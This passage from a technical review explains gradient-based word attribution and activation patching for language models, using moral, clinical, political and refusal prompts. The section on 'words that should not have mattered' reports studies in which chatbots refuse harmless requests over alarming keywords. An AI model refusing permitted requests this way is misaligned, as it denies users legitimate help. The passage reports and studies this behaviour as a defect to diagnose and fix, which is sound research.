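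Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. They compare it to Judea Pearl's example of a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot a prisoner. Stopping either soldier would not save the prisoner, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither caused the death. They found self-repair in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The two words can still receive credit for the information they supply, because it reaches the output by a separate route through the head, but the scores leave out their role in attracting the head's attention.

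### Normalisation

Language models repeatedly rescale their hidden states to a standard size. A simplified version of this step divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has a length of 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8). The slopes of the first output, 0.6, with respect to the two inputs are 0.128 and −0.096. Gradient times input gives

$$3 \times 0.128 + 4 \times (-0.096) = 0.384 - 0.384 = 0$$

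The output is 0.6, but the total credit is zero. Gradient times input measures the effect of lengthening a vector, and normalisation removes that effect. In a real model, some credit remains because each layer also passes on an unnormalised copy of the hidden state.

The same example helps explain why gradients are large near a zero baseline. One per cent of the way along the path, the vector is (0.03, 0.04), which normalises to the same (0.6, 0.8), but the slopes are 100 times as steep. Nearly the whole rise from 0 to 0.6 happens immediately after the path leaves zero, and IG with 20 equal steps misses it. The two entries of the score are about 1.4 and −1.4. Adding them gives the word a score of 0, while taking the length of the vector, as Liu and colleagues did for IG, gives about 2. Neither is close to 0.6. IG's poor result in their tests may therefore be partly due to how they combined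 the entries, since taking the length keeps large values that would cancel in a sum.

Normalisation causes another kind of self-repair. Removing one contribution to a hidden state shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. Edin and colleagues point out that ordinary gradients include this compensation and so underestimate the removed contribution.

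### Better paths

In 2021 Soumya Sanyal and Xiang Ren proposed discretised integrated gradients, which replaces the straight line with a path through points close to the embeddings of real words. This avoids giving the model nearly empty inputs. But the words at a given point on the path may not form a sensible sentence, and the analyst still has to choose a baseline.

Sequential integrated gradients, which Joseph Enguehard introduced in 2023, gives each word its own path. The method moves one word from the baseline to its real embedding while the rest of the prompt stays in place, so most of the input is always normal text. If the analyst adds up the entries, completeness guarantees that the word's score is

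$$S(i) = F(x) - F(x \text{ with word } i \text{ at the baseline})$$

An analyst could get this number without gradients by replacing the word and running the model again. This is a deletion test on one word, so it can distinguish some rules that ordinary IG cannot. In the example of the cure and the danger of death, each fact scores 1 if the model needs both, 0.5 if it adds their effects, and 0 if either is enough. Two irrelevant facts would also score 0.

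### Changing the backward pass

Relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each operation. The total relevance is meant to stay the same in every layer. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the prompt. If an attention weight of 0.6 multiplies a value of 2, the product is 1.2, but gradient times input assigns 1.2 to each factor, or 2.4 in all. AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for language models, assigns half of the product to each factor. An earlier version treated attention weights as constants, which leaves out how words affect where attention goes.

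Edin and colleagues' method, GIM, combines this halving with two other changes. It treats the divisor in each normalisation step as a constant, so in the example above the first entry gets 0.6 and the second gets 0. It also recomputes softmax as if the raw scores were half as far apart, but only during the backward pass, so the model's answer does not change. The weight of 0.99 becomes 0.91, and the product of the two weights, which determines the slope, rises from 0.01 to 0.08.

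The comparison covered seven models and six tasks. HateXplain, in which a model judges whether a post is hate speech, is the task closest to a value judgment. The table shows comprehensiveness, the average drop after deleting the highest-scored words, for three of the models.

| Method | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| IG | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
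| AttnLRP | not available | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| GIM | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

IG nearly matched the best method on one model and failed completely on another. AttnLRP and GIM were more consistent, though Edin and colleagues had chosen one of GIM's settings using Gemma-2 2B on this dataset. AttnLRP has no result for Gemma because nobody had implemented it for those models. Suzuki and colleagues see this as a general drawback, since each new operation requires new rules.

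Removing GIM's changes one at a time gives some idea of which problem matters most. For Llama-3.2 1B on a set of yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 without the softmax change, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.36 without the fixed normalisation. For Qwen-2.5 3B, however, removing the fixed normalisation raised comprehensiveness on five of the six tasks, so the changes do not help every model equally.

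GIM's softmax change estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that this suits some questions but not others. If an analyst asks whether the answer depended on the child being in danger, the joint effect of "dying" and "child" is relevant. But if the analyst asks what would happen without the word "dying", the correct answer is "no effect" if "child" would supply the same information.

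### Adding curvature

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, address vanishing gradients with second derivatives, which measure how fast the slope itself changes. Their score for token $i$ is

$$S(i) = M_i \left( \beta\, C_i + \gamma\, I_i \right)$$

$M_i$ estimates how much information flows from the token to the prediction through the attention heads. $C_i$ is the curvature of the answer's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, and $I_i$ is the change in the model's predictions when the token is masked. Both weights, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, are 0.5.

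Curvature is useful when the slope is zero at a peak or trough, but it is little use on a plateau. The paper gives the example of $\log(1 + e^u)$. At $u = -10$, its slope and curvature are both about 0.00005, yet moving $u$ to 10 raises the function from almost 0 to about 10. On a plateau like this, only the masking term, which does not use gradients, can detect the word's effect.

The curvature term also treats each token separately. If a model multiplies two facts, as in $x_1 x_2$, the slope with respect to $x_1$ does not depend on $x_1$. The curvature for each fact is therefore zero, and the term leaves out the interaction between them.

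HETA's reported results are far better than other methods'. On one benchmark with Llama-3.1 70B, it scored 9.9 on a version of the deletion test, while the next-best method scored 1.55. But this version uses attribution scores as the probabilities of keeping each word, and Huang and Chan found that this design favours methods that keep more text.

A second test used 2,000 paragraphs that each joined an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. Pramanik and colleagues define the result as the share of the total score on the science passage minus the share on the story. That difference must lie between −1 and 1, but they report 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, so their formula cannot have produced those numbers. IG's results, from −0.41 to −0.28, are within the possible range. They would fit a bias towards early tokens, since the story came first, but they are weak evidence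 because the same table contains impossible values. HETA also needs more time and memory than ordinary gradients, especially for long texts.

### Scoring the whole prediction

Liu and colleagues avoid the baseline and the path altogether. They start from the model's final hidden state $y$, which determines every logit. For each token $t$, a matrix called the Jacobian, $J_t$, contains the slope of every entry of $y$ with respect to every entry of the token's embedding. Computing the whole matrix would take thousands of backward passes, so they choose one direction $v$ and calculate

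$$S(t) = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

This vector-Jacobian score is the most that a small change to the token's embedding could move $y$ along $v$, relative to the size of the change. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. In one example, that pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass.

The choice of $v$ determines what the score explains. Semantic Scope uses the row of the output matrix that produces a chosen word's logit, so the score is the norm of that logit's gradient. For the medicine prompt, an analyst could subtract the row for "wrong" from the row for "justified" to explain the difference between their logits. Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. Lengthening $y$ without changing its direction increases all the differences between logits, so this score identifies tokens that affect the model's confidence.

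Fisher Scope looks for tokens that change the predicted probabilities as a whole. The standard measure of such a change, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. It therefore has its minimum at the actual prompt, where its gradient is zero for every word. Liu and colleagues use its curvature instead:

$$F = W^\top \left( \text{diag}(p) - p p^\top \right) W$$

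$W$ is the output matrix and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. A small movement of $y$ changes the prediction most when it is along the direction $v$. The formula requires only $W$ and $p$, so Fisher Scope uses second-order information but takes only as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

If "justified" and "wrong" were the only possible next words, this matrix would reduce to

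$$F = p(1-p)\, d d^\top, \qquad d = w_{\text{justified}} - w_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $w$ is a word's row in the output matrix. $v$ would have the same direction as $d$, and Fisher Scope would rank the prompt's words in the same order as the gradient norm of the answer contrast. With a full vocabulary, the most sensitive direction might instead separate "wrong" from "questionable", or adjectives from other words. The score would then measure each prompt word's influence on a difference that has little to do with the verdict.

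Liu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA consists of stories whose last word people can guess only from the whole passage, and IWSLT2017 contains German talks with English translations. They replaced the top 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens with zero vectors and combined the changes in the correct word's log-probability into one figure, where more negative is better.

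| Model and task | Random | IG | Gradient times input | Semantic | Temperature | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B, stories | −0.26 | −1.19 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Llama-3.2 1B, translation | −0.30 | −1.04 | −1.04 | −1.06 | −1.09 | −1.08 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, stories | −0.23 | −0.69 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, translation | −0.19 | −0.61 | −0.77 | −0.78 | −0.76 | −0.80 |
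| Qwen2.5 1.5B, stories | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, translation | −0.25 | −1.36 | −1.35 | −1.24 | −1.38 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, stories | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | −0.20 | −1.12 | −1.11 | −1.01 | −1.20 | −1.15 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | −0.42 | −0.69 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| Gemma-3 1B, translation | −0.41 | −0.87 | −1.36 | −1.30 | −1.29 | −1.39 |
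| Gemma-3 4B, stories | −0.29 | −1.50 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | −0.18 | −1.34 | −1.17 | −1.06 | −0.99 | −1.20 |

Every method beat random scores. IG did much worse than gradient times input on Llama-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B but about as well on both Qwen models, so the distortion depends on the model. The best of the three Scopes significantly outperformed the better of the other two gradient methods in ten of the twelve rows. Many of these leads are small, and Liu and colleagues used the same passages to pick the best method in each group and to compare those methods.

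Fisher and Temperature Scope receive no information about which word is correct, yet they usually did at least as well as methods that explain that word's logit. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that change the whole prediction are mostly the ones its likely words depend on. That is reassuring for a passage with one natural ending, but less so for a moral prompt, where the words that make the model more confident need not be the ones that separate "justified" from "wrong". Like the gradient norm, these scores have no sign.

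IG clearly outperformed the other methods on translation with Gemma-3 4B. Liu and colleagues suspect the model's architecture is the reason, since it has five layers of short-range attention for every layer of full attention. The test may also have favored IG, because it replaced tokens with zeros, which were also IG's baseline. When Liu and colleagues used padding tokens instead, IG scored −0.42 and Temperature Scope −0.48. Padding also made the methods almost indistinguishable on Gemma-3 1B, where they all scored between −0.80 and −0.81 on stories, compared with −0.63 for random scores.

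### What exact scores would leave open

Some of these problems would remain even if the scores were exact. If a model uses its first tokens as attention sinks, changing their embeddings does disturb the answer, so an exact score for "Stealing" would combine this effect with that of the word's meaning. Self-repair is also a real effect, and when two words supply the same information, removing either one alone has little effect. Retraining the model could still change which of two correlated inputs ranks higher, as in Caraker and colleagues' lending example.

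Someone would still have to decide what it means for a word to be absent. Without "dying", the child might be healthy, mildly ill, or in a state of health that the prompt leaves open, and a model could reasonably answer these cases differently. Anyone who wants to know whether the child's condition mattered has to say which case is the right comparison.

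## What have word scores shown on value-laden prompts?

Researchers have computed word scores for decisions about toxicity, medical risk, politics and refusals, but seldom for dilemmas like the medicine theft. They have often used the scores to identify words that affect an answer. Some scores have also shown that a model depends on words that should be irrelevant, which is the most useful result so far. Showing that a particular consideration produced an answer is much harder, because different considerations can give a word the same score.

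### Finding the words that move an answer

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, used IG to find the tokens in a prompt that favour a good reply over a bad one. Their target extends the answer contrast to two whole replies:

$$F = \log p(y_{\text{good}} \mid x) - \log p(y_{\text{bad}} \mid x)$$

For toxicity, the good reply is harmless and the bad one is toxic. The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from Toxigen (toxic language), TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) and FaithEval (whether a model sticks to a text it is given). On TruthfulQA, deleting the tokens with the most negative scores raised $F$ substantially, and deleting those with the most positive scores lowered it. The signs of the scores were therefore generally right, though TruthfulQA tests factual beliefs more than values.

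Nguyen and colleagues then used the scores to change the models' behaviour. In each of 50 examples, they masked the three tokens with the most positive scores and recorded how the last token's hidden state changed in every layer. They did the same for the three tokens with the most negative scores. They used these changes to compute a steering vector for each layer, and added the vectors to the hidden states while the model answered new questions. If the scores were uninformative, masking three random tokens should work just as well. The table shows Llama's accuracy in per cent. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the prompt.

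| How they chose the tokens | Toxigen | Average of the three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.10 | 50.08 |
| At random | 52.66 | 52.81 |
| Plain gradient | 55.28 | 55.36 |
| SmoothGrad | 58.32 | 58.17 |
| IG | 60.94 | 59.75 |

IG beat random tokens by 8.3 points on Toxigen, which is good evidence that it found tokens that matter. Random tokens still produced over a third of IG's gain, or about 15 per cent when measured from the higher unsteered score of 51.19 in the paper's main results. On TruthfulQA, explaining the contrast between replies beat explaining one reply at a time by two points for Llama and three for Qwen.

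But the steering vector summarises 50 prompts, so it can work well even if the scores for any one prompt are poor. Nguyen and colleagues used only five steps for IG, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend. Five steps may be enough to pick three tokens but not to measure their effects. Steering could also succeed if the highest-scored tokens were insults and names of groups, which often signal that a text is toxic without showing what is wrong with it.

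Word scores can also guide training. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trained models on open-ended questions, many of them medical, using a frozen copy of the model from before this training as the judge. The judge is given a reply and a criterion, such as whether the reply advises seeing a doctor, and outputs True or False. Ordinary training gives every token in the reply the same reward. Grad2Reward scores each token by gradient times input for the log-probability of the judge's verdict, then uses softmax to turn the scores into shares of the reward. If a three-token reply had scores of 2, 1 and 0, the tokens would get about 67, 24 and 9 per cent of the reward (at a temperature of 1).

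Qwen2.5-1.5B's result on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, rose from 32.2 before training to 39.5 with equal rewards and 44.5 with token rewards. Token rewards did better than equal rewards for all three models on all four datasets. The HealthBench result was at most 38.7 when gradient norms replaced gradient times input, so the sign of the scores seems to have helped.

In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the opposite with reward models that grade the steps of mathematical and visual reasoning. Training went better when they used only the size of each score and ignored its sign. They warn that the scores can be noisy, so they give every token the full reward for its step and use the scores only to decide how much to add.

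Better training doesn't show that the high-scoring tokens made a reply good. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their method with a reply about malaria drugs, which they praise for its accuracy. The reply describes chloroquine as ineffective against one of the two main malaria parasites, but a few lines later as effective against most strains. The gradients explain only the judge's verdicts, which can improve without the reply becoming coherent.

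### When a value changes the score of a fact

In their clinical-risk study, Liu and colleagues asked models to rate patients' risk of diabetes as HIGH or LOW, and mapped the token scores for one patient, a 50-year-old woman with a glucose reading of 148. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-70B, the high-scoring tokens included "glucose", "148" and "diabetes", but also "Hg", which is part of a unit of measurement. They then added a sentence stating that missing a future case of diabetes is exactly as bad as a false alarm. The scores of "148" and "diabetes" shifted from favouring HIGH towards favouring LOW, although the patient was the same.

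The added sentence comes after the patient's details, and the model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at "148" was identical in both prompts. Only the gradient differed, because the later sentence changed how the glucose reading affected the answer. A fact's score can therefore depend on a value judgment elsewhere in the prompt, and shading on "148" would not reveal this dependence.

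Liu and colleagues call these maps illustrative, and maps from one patient can't show more than an example. The effect on the answers is better established. Across all 768 patients, the same sentence moved this model's log-odds towards LOW by a median of 1.125.

### Political words

In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues examined which words led Llama-3.2 1B to predict that a person was a "liberal" or a "conservative". Their Semantic Scope method attributed "liberal" mainly to "Columbia" and "conservative" to "the South". They reasonably present this as a sign of potential political bias, but they ran their deletion tests on stories and translations, not on this example. The score also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a word raised or lowered a label's logit. And because it explains the logit of only one word at a time, "Columbia" might have raised the logits of both labels. An analyst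 could check by replacing "Columbia" with another university and measuring how the gap between the "liberal" and "conservative" logits changes.

Another example uses instructions of the kind developers give a chatbot. Semantic Scope attributed the model's prediction of "truthful" mainly to the word "deceive" in the prompt, and its prediction of "nice" mainly to "argue". These predictions may reflect what the instructions rule out, or they may reflect a learned pattern that words often appear near their opposites. Either would produce high scores on the same words.

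*Rationale-Guided Knowledge Distillation for Cross-Lingual Stance Detection* (2026) used integrated gradients (IG) on classifiers that decide whether a text is for or against a political proposal. One text about giving foreigners a vote in local elections reads "They hold social gatherings, why should they be excluded?" The writer favours the proposal, but the word "excluded" misled an ordinary classifier. For the improved classifier, IG highlights the whole phrase "why should they be excluded".

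The first map is a useful diagnosis, since "excluded" on its own suggests opposition. The second is weaker evidence that the improved classifier processed the phrase as a unit, because IG could produce the same shading for a classifier that just added up a small contribution from each word. Rewriting the text as "they should be excluded" would better distinguish these two kinds of classifier, since it keeps most of the words but reverses the meaning.

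Word scores are easier to interpret when the question is about vocabulary. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) applied IG to BERTAgent, a classifier that rates how strongly a text expresses agency, meaning the pursuit of goals. For other traits with few labelled examples, such as objectification, they deliberately overfitted classifiers, then used IG to list the words that distinguished one category from another. Psychologists can use these words to build dictionaries whether or not there is a reason behind the classifier's answer.

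### Words that should not have mattered

An analyst can see that a model has relied on the wrong word without knowing the right verdict. Refusals give clear examples, because chatbots sometimes reject a harmless request that contains an alarming word.

*EVOREFUSE* (2025) introduced a test set of 582 requests that look dangerous. To produce them, an automated search had GPT-4o add sensitive words, strong emotion or alarming context to requests, then kept the versions that Llama-3.1-8B seemed most likely to refuse. Three annotators rated about 93 per cent of the final requests safe, yet Llama refused 65 per cent of them. On refused examples, gradient scores were higher for sensitive keywords than for the surrounding context.

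The highlighted words had no harmful meaning in these requests, so an auditor could use the heat map to identify a likely defect and see what might need changing. But the search favoured requests with such words, so the result does not show how often they cause refusals in ordinary use. Training on similar requests with helpful replies cut Llama's refusal rate on the test set to 30 per cent, while its refusal rate on a benchmark of genuinely harmful requests fell only from 94 to 89 per cent. The training did not use the gradient scores, so its success shows that the defect could be fixed but does not confirm that the scores had found its cause.

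Establishing that a word caused a refusal requires changing the word. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that models had refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym that had no association with harm. They chose the word by its effect on the model's hidden states, not by its gradient. Across eight models, the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing a word that their measure rated unimportant changed it by at most 2 points. Appending an unrelated alarming word to harmless requests that Qwen3.5-4B almost never refused raised the refusal rate by 37 points more than appending a neutral word did.

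*Think Before Refusal* (2025) measured the influence of alarming words in five safe requests by replacing words such as "kill" with words such as "love". It found that models that had learned to reflect on a request before answering relied less on the alarming words. But a replacement has to keep the meaning, and changing "kill" to "love" also changes what the user is asking for. Five requests are also too few for a general conclusion.

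People also largely agree on what is irrelevant in hiring. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different signs of gender and ethnic group, and asked models to estimate a salary for each version. In all ten combinations of model and evaluator role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 per cent.

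A heat map might easily miss a gap of this size. The gap is about $780 to $2,260 on an average estimate of $80,000, and the words for the applicant's profession and experience would probably have much larger scores. The comparison detects the gap because it averages over thousands of résumés. But it can't show which detail is responsible, because Keita and colleagues changed names, titles, pronouns, affiliations and descriptions together. Word scores could help researchers choose which detail to vary next.

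The attribution method itself can also give an irrelevant word a high score. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) compared methods and found that each tends to favour certain words and positions, which vary with the type of model and the random seed. For instance, IG tended to score full stops higher than commas. If a map highlights an applicant's name, an analyst should check whether replacing the name changes the decision before concluding that the model is biased.

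### What a high score on "medicine" could mean

Suppose a model's answer contrast for the medicine prompt is clearly positive and "medicine" has a score of +0.9. The word may have mattered because medicine meets an urgent need, because it is replaceable and the owner loses little, or because the law sometimes excuses theft in an emergency. Or the model may have used none of these considerations. Texts about medicine are often about care and help, so the word alone could make approving words more likely. Dasdan and colleagues describe a related possibility, the vocabulary-trap hypothesis, in which incidental wording changes a verdict even though the morally relevant content stays the same. They propose it for testing, based on observations of a single model.

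If these effects simply added up, the score would be

$$S = n + p + l + a$$

where $n$, $p$, $l$ and $a$ are the contributions of need, property, legality and association. A score of 0.9 is one equation with four unknowns. It fits a model that responds only to need ($n = 0.9$) and a model that responds only to the word's associations ($a = 0.9$). It also fits a model in which need contributes 1.5 and concern for the owner's property takes away 0.6. A more accurate attribution method would measure $S$ more accurately and leave the division of $S$ just as open.

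An analyst can change the prompt in ways that should affect one contribution more than the others, rather than interpreting the score on its own.

| Possible source of the score | Change to the prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Add that the medicine can no longer help the child | The contrast falls sharply |
| Property | Add that this is the owner's only dose | The contrast falls sharply |
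| Legality | Add that the law makes no exception for emergencies | The contrast falls sharply |
| Association | Replace "medicine" with "a toy medicine kit" | The contrast hardly falls |

These tests can rule out simple explanations. If the contrast stayed the same when the prompt described a toy medicine kit, it would be hard to argue that the model was responding to the child's medical need. If the contrast mostly disappeared, association alone could not explain the score.

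Each change also has effects the analyst doesn't intend. Adding that the owner has only one dose increases the loss of property, but it also suggests that the owner may be ill, which creates a second need. A toy kit is cheaper than medicine, and a dying child might still enjoy it, so stealing it might seem forgivable for a new reason. The comparisons therefore add unknowns as well as equations. The effects may also not be additive. The owner's loss might count only when the medicine is useless, in which case no fixed value of $p$ would describe it.

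To test whether legality explains the score for "medicine", the analyst could end the sentence with "is legally" and compare "permitted" with "forbidden". If "medicine" had a high score for the moral contrast and almost none for the legal one, the legal explanation would be much less plausible. If it scored highly for both, the model might be deriving one judgment from the other or using a general sense of approval for both. Liga and colleagues designed their minimal pairs to make a similar distinction between responses to moral content, to any judgment of conduct by a norm, and to the cue word "morally".

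### What a low score on "child" could mean

If "child" has a score near zero, the person's age may not affect the model's decision. Another possibility, at least if the analyst used a plain gradient, is that "child" adds little because "dying" has already produced as much sympathy as the model can represent. The word may also have two effects that cancel out. It could favour "justified" because children are vulnerable, and "wrong" because stories about children often teach that stealing is bad.

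Replacing "child" with "man" would not settle the matter, because the contrast could stay the same in all three cases. The analyst could also remove "dying". Suppose the four prompts gave these invented contrasts:

| | child | man |
|---|---|---|
| With "dying" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Without "dying" | 0.3 | −0.2 |

Age affects the model's answers, since it makes a difference of 0.5 when nobody is dying. Saturation, a limit in the network, would predict exactly these four answers. So would a moral principle that many people would defend, that all lives count the same when death is at stake but children deserve more allowance in lesser trouble.

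Testing more prompts might distinguish the two explanations. A limit on sympathy should also hide the effect of other sympathetic details, such as the family's poverty, while the principle about equal lives would not. But the analyst would have to think of the principle first, and would not find it in the original map's scores.

### Weights that no word carries

The medicine prompt has no token for how much a theft counts against saving a life. The clinical-risk study by Liu and colleagues shows that models can differ widely in how they weigh such considerations. Whether to rate a patient HIGH depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a case than to raise a false alarm. Given the same prompt, with no sentence about how bad each error would be, the four models weighed the errors differently.

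| Model | Rated HIGH among patients with diabetes | Rated HIGH among patients without diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |

The prompts were the same, so these differences must come from the models. An attribution map could show a higher score on "148" for Qwen-2.5-7B than for Llama-3.1-8B, but it would not show whether Qwen-2.5-7B assigns the reading a higher risk or gives more weight to avoiding a missed case.

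One might try to solve this by putting the weight into the prompt, as Liu and colleagues did with sentences stating, for example, that a missed case costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. The weight then has a token, "20", which can receive a score. A high positive score in favour of HIGH would look like evidence that the model was weighing the costs correctly.

Liu and colleagues tested how four models respond to the costs of errors, using three phrasings. A model should move towards HIGH when missed cases become costlier and towards LOW when false alarms do. They raised the cost ratio from 2 to 20, once with missed cases as the costlier error and once with false alarms. The answers moved in the right direction both times in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and phrasing. In eight of the other ten, the response was mostly the same whichever error had the higher cost, so the models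 seem to have reacted to the larger number more than to its meaning. The two successes were the larger models with the original phrasing, and both models failed when the same costs were worded differently.

### How far comparison prompts can go

The cost experiment is also the best argument for comparison prompts. A high score on "20" could mean that the model is weighing costs or that it is reacting to a large number. Swapping the two errors while keeping the number separates these explanations. This works because decision theory determines in advance which way the answer should move, and the two prompts use almost the same words.

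Many moral questions lack such a standard. No universally accepted theory specifies how far the contrast should fall if the medicine is the owner's only dose. But most people, whatever they think of the theft, would agree that it is harder to justify if the medicine cannot work. If the contrast does not fall in that case, the model is not responding properly to need, whichever verdict it gives, though a fall is weaker evidence that it is responding properly.

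Changing a prompt can show that a word caused a refusal without showing why. When Zhang and colleagues added an unrelated alarming word to a harmless request, they knew that the word had caused the extra refusals. In 98.6 per cent of the refusals, the reply treated the added word as part of what the user wanted. The model may therefore have refused because it misread the request, rather than because it reacted to the word alone. A developer would have to improve the model's reading in the first case and weaken its reaction to the word in the second.

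Comparison prompts are most useful when the candidate explanations predict different answers. They can show that a model responds to whether the medicine works, across many wordings. But two models could pass every such test while working differently. One might represent the child's need and weigh it against the theft. The other might have learned which thefts people tend to excuse, and those happen to be the ones that meet a serious need. The contrast falls in both models when the medicine is useless, when the child has recovered, and when a toy replaces the medicine. If the second model has learned people's reactions well enough, the analyst cannot use the answers to tell the two models apart.

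## How do gradient scores compare with activation patching?

Activation patching changes one part of the network during a run, without changing the prompt, and measures how much that part affects the answer. It may therefore be able to distinguish two models that always give the same answers but work differently. But it needs a separate run for every part, so researchers often estimate the effects with gradients instead.

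### Copying one component

Patching starts from a minimal pair. Suppose the prompts are "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and "Stealing medicine for a healthy child is morally", with invented answer contrasts of 0.7 and −0.5. They should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one prompt corresponds to a position in the other. To test one component, such as an attention head at "morally", an analyst would:

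1. Run the model on the "healthy" prompt and store the head's output.
2. Run it on the "dying" prompt and record the contrast, 0.7.
3. Run it on the "dying" prompt again, but replace the head's output with the stored one and let the model recompute everything that comes later.
4. Record the new contrast.

If the new contrast is 0.4, the head's effect is −0.3, a quarter of the 1.2 difference between the two prompts. Repeating this for every head and feed-forward block gives a score for each of these components rather than for each part of the prompt. Copying from the "healthy" run into the "dying" run, called noising, tests whether the head's usual output is necessary for the verdict. Copying in the other direction, called denoising, tests whether that output is enough to change the other prompt's verdict.

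A gradient score for the word "dying" combines all the routes by which the word affects the answer, while patching can show which components the effect passes through. Patching also measures the full effect of changing one value to another, whereas a gradient measures the slope at one point. Patching is not implementation invariant, so it can give different results for two models whose outputs always match.

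We still can't tell from the effect of −0.3 what the head carries. It could be information about the child's need or just the sad tone of the word "dying", since both differ between the prompts.

### What the pair leaves out

The choice of the second prompt limits what patching can find. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden states over the shared opening "Stealing medicine for a" are identical in both runs. Copying them changes nothing, so every component at those positions has a measured effect of zero, even if the theft matters a great deal to the verdict. Finding the components that respond to the theft would require a different second prompt, perhaps one that begins with "Buying".

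*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, makes the same point about a standard test sentence, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which the model should complete with "Mary". If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests how the model prefers "Mary" to the random name, which is different from how it produces "Mary".

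Patching therefore shares a limitation with word scores. If a model gives property the same weight in both prompts, and the components responsible behave identically in both runs, copying activations between the runs will not reveal those components.

How the answer is measured also matters. Mueller and colleagues use the difference between two logits, as the answer contrast does, but they say no measure is perfect.

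### Estimating every effect at once

Each exact test by activation patching needs its own forward pass, so the compute required grows with the number of components. *AtP*, a study of gradient approximations to patching, calculates that a 1,024-token prompt gives the model Chinchilla 70B about 2.7 billion neurons to test, counting each neuron once per token.

Attribution patching, which the researcher Neel Nanda proposed, estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Let $a$ be a component's activity on the "dying" prompt and $a'$ its activity on the "healthy" prompt, with $\delta = a' - a$. Write $C(a)$ for the answer contrast as a function of this activity. The exact effect of patching is

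$$\Delta = C(a + \delta) - C(a)$$

If the contrast changed at a constant rate between the two values, this would equal the gradient times the difference in activity:

$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla C(a) \cdot \delta$$

The forward passes give $a$ and $a'$ for every component, and the backward pass gives every gradient. The formula is similar to gradient times input, but it multiplies the gradient by the difference in activations between two real runs instead of by the whole embedding.

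Suppose the head's output is a single number, 5 on the "dying" prompt and 3 on the "healthy" one, so $\delta = -2$. If the slope at 5 is 0.1, the estimate is $0.1 \times (-2) = -0.2$. The exact effect was −0.3, so the estimate has the right sign but is a third too small.

### Early tests

In an early comparison with exact patching, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) reported larger errors. It scored the connections between components in a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions. The gradient estimates explained only 27 per cent of the variation in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and tended to be about twice as large. For the connection with the biggest error, the effect levelled off as the activation moved from one value to the other, so a straight line drawn from the starting slope overshot.

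The estimates were still good at finding the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. On two of three tasks they did better than ACDC, an established search method that uses exact patching. Inaccurate scores can pick out the important connections as long as those connections score higher than the rest. Syed and colleagues caution that the hand-identified circuits they used as the answer key are imperfect.

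For someone who uses gradient estimates to decide which components to examine, missing a component is worse than overestimating one, because nobody will look at the missed component again. *AtP* identifies two causes of such misses. The softmax in an attention head can saturate, and a component's direct effect on the answer can nearly cancel its indirect effect through later components. For example, if the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

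The proposed remedy repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. An indirect effect that passes through the blocked layer then cannot cancel the direct effect. In the paper's feed-forward neuron example, two of the three components that this method recovered did have direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects.

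*AtP* recommends using the estimates as a filter. An analyst ranks all components by their estimates, then runs activation patching on the top ones to remove false positives. Patching random groups of the remaining components gives a statistical upper bound on the size of any missed effect.

### Where the error comes from

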